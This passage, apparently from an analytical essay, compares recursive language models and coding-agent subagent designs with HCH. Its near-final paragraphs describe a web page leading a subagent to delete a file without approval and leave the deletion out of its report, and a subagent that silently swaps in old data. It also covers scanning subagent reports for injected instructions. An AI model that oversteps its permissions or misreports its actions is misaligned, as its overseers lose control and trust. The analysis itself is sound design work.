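Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to act as the root. They collected 2,250 runs in which the much larger Qwen3-Coder was the root and Qwen3-8B answered the subcalls. After removing failures and runs with only one step, they had 1,072 left and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the root's output at each step. Before training, they corrected common mistakes in these runs, because 16 per cent of the steps misused the command for giving a final answer. Training took 48 H100 GPU-hours. The training raised Qwen3-8B's scores on the four main tasks by a median of 28.3 per cent and made its runs more than three times as fast.

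This resembles the second model in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, which learned how H asks subquestions and composes answers. However, the small model learned from a larger model rather than a person, and its training didn't distill the whole tree, so it still needs its session and subcalls.

### Is the stored prompt a pointer?

A node in strong HCH can open a pointer, pass it on, or leave it closed. Likewise, the root can print part of the stored input, put part of it in a message, or ignore it. The root can do the same with replies, because the code can store a reply without printing it.

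But the root can also run code over unopened data. In the festival example, the code searched 8.3 million tokens, and its matches determined what GPT-5 saw next. In strong HCH, the contents of a closed pointer can't affect anything until some node opens it, so searching the 512-page town history took 1,023 nodes.

This difference doesn't disqualify the method, because HCH doesn't specify what tools H has. A person with a computer can search a file that she hasn't read, and HCH for that person is a tree in which everyone has a computer. The stored input is then a pointer in the strong-HCH sense, and H also has a tool that works on closed pointers.

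Using a keyword search changes the safety argument. The search can't be manipulated by the text it scans, and it reduces how much text the nodes read. But it also discards evidence before any node can judge it. GPT-5's code stopped after five matches for each word. This hardly matters for a rare word like "dinengdeng", but the search for "festival" may never have got past the first few documents.

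Whether the *messages* contain pointers depends on the kind of subcall. A plain call receives its text written out in full, up to about 500,000 characters, and has to read all of it. With `rlm_query`, the child receives the data as a variable in its own session, and can search it, pass on a piece or leave it unread. This variable is a copy, so the parent can't change it later. The child can also return a variable it has never printed, and the parent can store that variable without reading it.

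### Variables that change

Roots often overwrite Python variables as they collect results. The variables still count as one node's working notes, which HCH allows, because subcalls return values to the code and don't write directly into the parent's session.

The session's access to the computer is more of a problem. According to *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, the page for the team's software library, the default session runs in the same process as the main program, with minimal protection. Code in that session might save a file or contact a website before the run finishes. If subcalls have sessions too, one might read a file that another wrote. The library can run sessions in separate sandboxes instead, and its developers advise against using the default in production.

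A user can also keep a session open for follow-up questions. The library then stores each new input under a new number, so earlier inputs remain available. This gives the root a memory, but each subcall still ends when it replies.

### When code combines the answers

In the multiplication example, H read three replies and copied the last. A recursive language model can combine replies that no node has read. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, Qwen3-Coder had subcalls label the trivia questions in batches of 100. Its code then found the 131 users whose questions had the right labels and listed all 8,515 pairs of them.

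Leaving judgment out of the pairing loses nothing, because the rule for making pairs is right whatever the labels are. Code also avoids the occasional slips that a tree of nodes would make in following the rule. The run failed because of the model. Qwen3-Coder tried to return the finished list, but the program didn't accept it. The model then repeated the labelling several times and finally wrote out an answer itself, which was wrong.

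Code is a poor substitute when the right response depends on the meaning of a reply. In an OOLONG run, Qwen3-Coder's code counted a reply as "numeric value" if it contained those words and not the name of the other category. The reply "this is not a numeric value" would have added one to the count. The counting code that Zhang and colleagues print also covers only the first 1,000 of the 3,182 questions, although the task forbade estimates. The final answer was correct, but readers couldn't tell from it that the model may have used a sample.

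The root can also print the replies and write new code, so it avoids Ought's objection to combining replies with a program written in advance. A node that combines answers in code still uses its judgment, but it judges the rule once instead of judging each reply. A substitution test should therefore show H the same notes and check whether she would also have left those replies unread.

### Grading the two setups

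The default setup here has a maximum depth of 1 and uses GPT-5 as the root, GPT-5-mini for the subcalls and the library's ordinary session. The fully recursive setup uses one model throughout and follows the `rlm` outline exactly, so every subcall is another full run.

| Feature | Default setup | Fully recursive setup |
|---|---|---|
| Recursion | Partly met: subcalls can't run code or make subcalls unless someone raises the depth | Met: every child has the same rights as its parent |
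| Context isolation | Met: a subcall sees only its text and has no tools | Met with a separate sandbox for each run, partly met with ordinary sessions |
| Pointers | Partly met: only the root has them | Met for data, but there are no pointers to agents |
| Bandwidth | Not met: a subcall can read about 500,000 characters | Not met: nodes can print long passages of free text |
| State (weak HCH) | Partly met: the root's code could act on the outside world | Met if the sandboxes have no outside access, otherwise partly met |
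| Who answers | Not met: GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini may answer differently | Partly met: one model answers, but nobody has compared it with a specified person |

Zhang and colleagues' runs at depths 2 and 3 fall between these columns. The lowest nodes in these runs are plain calls without a session, so they cannot run code or make subcalls. If the depth limit removed only the subcalls, each of the lowest nodes would still have a session, like the root at depth 0.

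Human nodes would also need far more than Ought's 15 minutes, because a subcall with 500,000 characters contains roughly 80,000 words.

The default setup is closest to weak HCH with one level of helpers, because its messages are plain text and each helper disappears after replying. It differs from weak HCH in that the root receives only a pointer to most of its task, and the helpers are a weaker model without a computer.

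The fully recursive setup is harder to place, but by number of differences it is closest to weak HCH with pointers to data added. It differs from weak HCH in only two ways, since its messages can contain pointers to data and its top node doesn't receive the whole task as text. It lacks three things that strong HCH requires: pointers to agents, follow-up questions to an agent that remembers, and access to that agent's earlier versions. The complexity results aren't evidence for strong HCH either, because a Python session with enough memory can run any algorithm without making a subcall.

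## Coding agents and orchestrators with subagents

Recursive language models make subcalls from inside the code they write. Zhang and colleagues point out that most agent programs instead give the model a separate tool for starting subagents. The model at the top, the orchestrator, uses this tool to give a subagent a written task. The subagent works on the task in its own context, with tools for reading files, running commands or searching the web, and then sends back a report.

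Suppose the town considering a flood wall also has a program that texts residents when the river is high, and a coding agent has to find out why some warnings arrive late. The orchestrator might ask a subagent to run the program's tests and report only the failures. The subagent reads 5,000 lines of output and sends a three-line reply, which is all the orchestrator sees.

OpenAI gives two reasons for keeping subagents' contexts separate, both about capability. Raw output can bury the requirements and decisions in the main conversation, and a model tends to do worse as its context fills with less relevant text. Developers separate the contexts mainly to save space, and only incidentally stop a subagent from tailoring its report to the answer its parent's context favors. When a subagent would work better with its parent's notes, developers have little reason to withhold them.

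### Claude Code and Codex

In March 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) listed several coding agents that support subagents. This section compares two, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The entries for Claude Code follow Anthropic's current documentation. The entries for Codex follow OpenAI's current documentation and a description of Codex's subagent tool reproduced in a post on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers.

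| Question | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Can subagents start subagents? | Yes, down to three layers by default | Yes in the newer version, but in June 2026 the default allowed only one layer |
| What context do they inherit? | A written task, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the repository's state. A fork inherits the whole conversation | The parent's whole conversation by default, or a chosen number of turns, or none |
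| Which files do they share? | The parent's working directory, unless a subagent gets its own copy of the repository | Usually the same project, and OpenAI warns that parallel edits can conflict |
| Can the parent send them further messages? | Yes, and they keep their full history, though some built-in kinds can't resume | Yes, and users can also open a subagent's conversation and redirect it |
| Which model runs them? | The parent's by default, though the user or Claude can choose another | The parent's by default, though the user can choose another |

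Claude Code's limits on recursion changed within months. Its subagents couldn't start other subagents until version 2.1.172. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gave a fixed limit of five layers. The limit is now three, and users can change it.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* limited Codex to one layer of subagents by default and advised users to keep that setting, because deeper delegation could multiply the number of agents and the cost. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2* (2026), a subagent that tried to start another at this setting got an error message. OpenAI's newer documentation doesn't list a depth setting, and according to the model's tool description on CSDN, a new agent has the same tools as its creator and can start subagents itself. For developers building their own programs on OpenAI's models, OpenAI's *Multi-agent* sets no fixed limit on tree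 depth or the number of subagents.

H decides for herself whether to ask a subquestion, but Codex usually starts subagents only when the user or the project's instructions call for them. In ChatGPT Work, a related product, the model can also delegate without being asked at the highest intelligence setting, Ultra.

Products usually limit how many agents run at once, whereas Ought's budget limits the total number of calls. Claude Code normally allows 20 subagents to run at the same time but sets no limit on how many it starts during a session. OpenAI's default for developers is three active subagents across the whole tree. A user who wants to cap a task's cost therefore needs another limit, such as one on spending.

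### The call structure of a recursive coding agent

The newer Codex is recursive by design, but its subcalls don't behave like the function calls in the ten-line `answer` program. Shi, who read Codex's source code, explains that each subagent is a thread, which here means a lasting conversation with an address. A function disappears when it returns. A thread can receive more messages, stop and start again, and survive until somebody archives or deletes it. In outline, an agent starts another like this:

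    spawn(task_name, message, turns):
        child ← new thread that holds the chosen turns of this conversation
        child's address ← this agent's address + "/" + task_name
        record this agent as the child's parent
        send message to child

Suppose the town wants its program to warn residents by text message for the first time. The agents might form this tree:

    /root                        add text-message warnings
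    ├── /root/gauge              read the river level
    └── /root/alerts             send the warnings
        └── /root/alerts/phones  check the phone numbers

The top agent starts `gauge` and `alerts`. When `alerts` finds that some phone numbers lack an area code, it starts `phones` to repair the list. `phones` returns its final answer to `alerts`, which can then continue its work and report to the top agent. If every agent uses the default for inherited turns, `phones` starts with the conversation of `alerts`, which itself started with the top agent's conversation. The lowest agent then begins with the most history, whereas in HCH it would begin with only its question.

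According to the CSDN description, a new agent can also message other running agents, and an agent elsewhere in the tree can reach it by its full address. For example, `phones` can ask `/root/gauge` how often the river level updates without involving their common ancestor. Strong HCH also lets one child question another, but only after some node has passed the first child a pointer to the second. A Codex address is a name that works for any agent that knows it, so reading the messages that parents send isn't enough to establish who can message whom.

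A Codex subagent's thread, like an ordinary chat, has only one current version. If the parent confuses the subagent, it can't go back to an earlier version of the thread, as it could in strong HCH. It can start a new subagent, but the new one won't have the work the first did before it was confused.

OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* describes another recursive design. In this open-source assistant, subagents can delegate down to five layers by default, and each agent can have five active children. If every agent used its full allowance, there would be 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents below the main one. Users can lower both limits and set a maximum time for each run.

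Extra layers of calls do increase what such a program can do in theory. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proves that a model with room for S steps in its context and only one layer of calls can solve only tasks that take up to about S² steps, roughly because it can start at most S subagents, each with room for S steps. But with room for 1,000 steps, a single layer already allows about a million, so a coding project is likely to reach its spending limit first.

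### What reaches a fresh subagent

An ordinary Claude Code subagent receives a snapshot from Git. In July 2026, Claude Code took this snapshot when the parent's session began. It now takes the snapshot when the subagent starts, so the snapshot can show what the parent has been doing.

Suppose the orchestrator suspects that the phone list causes the late warnings and has begun to change the file that handles it. It then asks a subagent, "Why do some warnings arrive late?" The subagent can see from the snapshot that the phone-list file has just changed, and it may start looking there. If the orchestrator had suspected the gauge instead, the same question would have come with a different snapshot. The arrangement therefore fails the non-interference test, even though the subagent has a fresh context and the orchestrator never stated its suspicion.

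Claude Code's built-in Explore agent, which searches a project, comes closer to a node of weak HCH. It starts without the usual instruction files or the snapshot, has no tools for writing or editing files, and may finish without giving its parent an identifier for follow-up questions. But it normally searches its parent's working directory, so it can still find the parent's unfinished changes.

A fork starts with the whole conversation, so it isn't isolated at all. By default, Claude can now start forks without the user asking. Forks are cheaper than fresh subagents for tasks that need the same background, because the program can reuse the model's processing of the shared conversation.

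### The dispute over shared context

In June 2025, Anthropic and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published apparently opposite advice on how much context subagents should share. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described an orchestrator that sends several subagents to search the web in parallel. A system with a Claude Opus 4 orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal research test. It was best at questions with many independent parts, such as finding the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500.

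Anthropic said its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and systems with several agents about 15 times as many. By those figures, the team of agents used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic also found that the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The 90.2 per cent improvement therefore doesn't show that dividing the work is better than letting one agent work for longer, though dividing it does let a system use more tokens than fit in one context.

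Cognition's *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, by Walden Yan, argued that agents should share their full history, not just individual messages. In Yan's example of building a copy of the game Flappy Bird, one subagent builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., and another builds a bird that doesn't match it. Giving both subagents the original request doesn't solve this, because each makes choices about style that the other can't see. In Yan's phrase, "actions carry implicit decisions". He recommended a single agent that works through the task in order, with another model to compress the history when it gets too long.

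Sharing the parent's history doesn't fully solve Yan's problem either. Two forks that start at the same moment both have their parent's full history, but neither has access to the other's later decisions. They can coordinate on a style only if the parent chose it before the split or if they exchange messages while they work. This is a reason to run dependent steps one after another, which Yan also recommended, and it applies to trees with isolated nodes too.

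The two companies disagreed less about programming than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research does. Yan noted that, at the time, Claude Code's subagents usually answered questions instead of writing code, and didn't work in parallel with the main agent. He thought these restrictions were sensible.

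Since then, the products have added more ways to share context, and their developers' advice has come to depend on the task. Anthropic recommends the main conversation when planning, implementation and testing share a lot of context, and subagents for self-contained work that can be reported in a summary. OpenAI recommends starting with tasks that mostly involve reading, and being more careful when several agents write. In its guidance for developers, it also recommends keeping dependent steps with the main agent and advises against using several agents when they would compete to change the same resource.

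### When several agents beat one

A fairer comparison gives one agent and several agents the same resources. Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement with the same tools and token budgets. In one arrangement, agents worked independently and the program merged their results. In others, an orchestrator directed the agents, or they discussed the task among themselves.

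The results depended mostly on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could examine different parts of a problem at once, an orchestrator with subagents scored about 81 per cent higher than one agent. On a planning task where each step changed which steps could follow, every arrangement with several agents scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than one agent. Using several agents also helped less, or made results worse, when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time.

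This fits the splitting premise in the argument for HCH's capability, because the financial questions divided into independent parts. The planning result is weaker evidence against HCH itself, because explaining the task to another agent uses up part of a fixed token budget, and an unlimited tree has no such budget.

Errors spread most when agents worked independently and nobody checked their results before the program merged them. An orchestrator caught some errors, but only if it had a reason to doubt a subagent's report. A subagent gives its parent such a reason when it says it couldn't open the gauge's records. If it silently uses last year's records instead, the mistake looks like any other finding by the time it reaches the top-level agent.

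Before the orchestrator reads a subagent's report, Claude Code scans it and flags text that imitates the program's own messages or mentions certain permission settings. It also labels the report as a subagent's words, which carry no authority from the user. These measures may help against hidden instructions, but Anthropic says that the scan doesn't determine whether content is malicious. The scan also won't find ordinary factual errors.

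Codex's June documentation described a stricter kind of report for batches of similar tasks. The user supplies a table, and Codex starts one worker per row. Each worker must report exactly once and can be required to fill in fixed fields, such as a file's name, its risk and a summary. Allowing only "low", "medium" or "high" for the risk would keep instructions out of that field, but the summary could still contain them.

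### Grading the designs

The table compares Claude Code and Codex with strong HCH because both products let a parent continue a conversation with a subagent. The columns show Claude Code's ordinary subagents, its forks, and the newer Codex with default settings.

| Feature | Claude Code, ordinary subagents | Claude Code, forks | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion | Partly met: subagents can start others but lack some of the main agent's tools | Partly met: a fork can't start another fork | Met: a new agent has its creator's tools and can start others |
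| Context isolation | Partly met: fresh context, but shared files and a snapshot of the repository | Not met: the fork receives the whole conversation | Not met: a new agent receives the whole conversation |
| Pointers | Partly met: messages can name files and agents, but other agents can change the files | Partly met, for the same reason | Partly met, for the same reason |
| Bandwidth | Not met: tasks, files and reports can contain long passages of free text | Not met | Not met |
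| State | Not met: subagents can change shared files and act before they reply | Not met | Not met |
| Who answers | Partly met if every agent uses the same model, otherwise not met | Partly met: a fork uses its parent's model | Partly met if every agent uses the same model, otherwise not met |

Some settings would change these grades. If the user limits Codex to one layer, or runs the June version with its default setting, recursion is only partly met. If the orchestrator tells Codex to pass on none of its conversation, isolation rises, but only to "partly met", because the agents can still read shared files. A different subagent definition can also lower a grade, for example by removing the tool for starting subagents. One such subagent affects only its own branch, but if every subagent lacks the tool, the program has a single layer of helpers.

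The last row can change without the user noticing. When the main conversation in Claude Code runs on Fable, the Explore subagent runs on Opus for subscribers and some other users. Nested subagents usually use the same model as the subagent that started them, so a reviewer running on the cheaper Haiku starts helpers that also run on Haiku. OpenAI likewise suggests a lighter model for subagents that scan many files. These choices save money, but they produce a tree in which a strong model calls weaker ones, as in Anthropic's research system.

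### Subagents that change the world

In HCH, a node's reply has no effect until its parent reads it, but a coding subagent can edit a file, install software or contact a website before its parent knows about it. This is the largest difference between these products and HCH, and adding more layers or clearing the subagents' contexts wouldn't remove it.

Suppose the function `river_level` in the town's program returns the level in feet. One subagent changes it to metres because the new gauge uses metres. Another adds a rule that sends a warning when `river_level` exceeds 12, meaning 12 feet. They edit different files, so Git merges their changes without reporting a conflict. The program now sends no warning until the river exceeds 12 metres.

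Each subagent did what its parent asked and could have passed its own tests. Claude Code can give every subagent a separate working copy of the repository, called a Git worktree. This stops the two from overwriting each other's files, but it doesn't share either one's choice of unit with the other. The parent has to state the unit in both tasks, or read both sets of changes and notice the contradiction.

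Permissions can also let one subagent affect another, even if they never touch the same file. When a background subagent in Claude Code needs approval for an action, the request appears in the user's main session. If the user approves that kind of action for the rest of the session, the approval applies to every agent in it, so a second subagent may then act without asking. Running the two in the opposite order changes which one has to stop for approval, so the program fails the order test even if each subagent has its own working copy.

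Some of this can be repaired if a subagent returns a proposed file edit as text instead of applying it. The parent then decides what to do with the proposal, as an HCH node does with any reply.

Git also provides something close to the pointers of strong HCH. It saves each version of a repository as a commit and computes the commit's identifier from its contents, so an agent that edits a file can't change what an existing identifier refers to. If a parent's message includes a commit's identifier, a subagent can work in a separate copy of that version and return the identifier of a new commit. The old version remains available, and the parent can combine several new versions or discard them. A program that required agents to share files this way would satisfy Christiano's ban on overwriting.

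Claude Code's worktrees come fairly close to this arrangement but don't enforce all of it. A separate copy protects only the files in the repository. When a subagent tests the warning program, 4,000 residents still get a real message. To meet the test for state, the self-calling program would have to block such effects too, for instance by running every test in a sandbox with no outside connection.

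### Is meta-execution the fairer comparison?

Christiano designed meta-execution to choose actions, so it seems to match a coding agent better than a tree that only answers questions does. The orchestrator's conversation and the current version of the repository can serve as the state, and the output of the last command as the input. A tree of nodes would then choose the next command, which is the action.

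The comparison with HCH suits a design in which only the orchestrator acts. Its subagents may search the code, compare explanations or propose changes, but only the orchestrator edits files or runs commands that affect anything else. The subagents just help it decide what to do, as nodes in HCH do. A user can approximate this in Claude Code by allowing only subagents that read. Restricting their editing tools isn't quite enough, because a subagent that can run ordinary commands can still change files that way.

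Even that design would lack much of what meta-execution requires. The orchestrator reads the user's request in full, while the top node in meta-execution first sees only pointers to the state and the input. The orchestrator also chooses most of its actions without calling subagents. A stricter version would be slow, because every command would need its own tree of calls.

The comparison fits less well when the subagents also act. Each one then has its own state and chooses its own actions, so the program contains several agents in a shared environment. Meta-execution is a way to build each of those agents out of smaller decisions. It doesn't give one agent a way to learn that another has, for example, changed feet to metres, even if a careful tree of decisions runs behind every command.

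Safety also depends more on whether subagents can act than on the choice of HCH variant. Suppose a web page leads a subagent to try to delete the phone list. If the subagent can only advise, the orchestrator has to approve the deletion, and it may reject the proposal as unrelated to late warnings. A subagent that can delete the file itself needs no approval, and its report may not mention the deletion.
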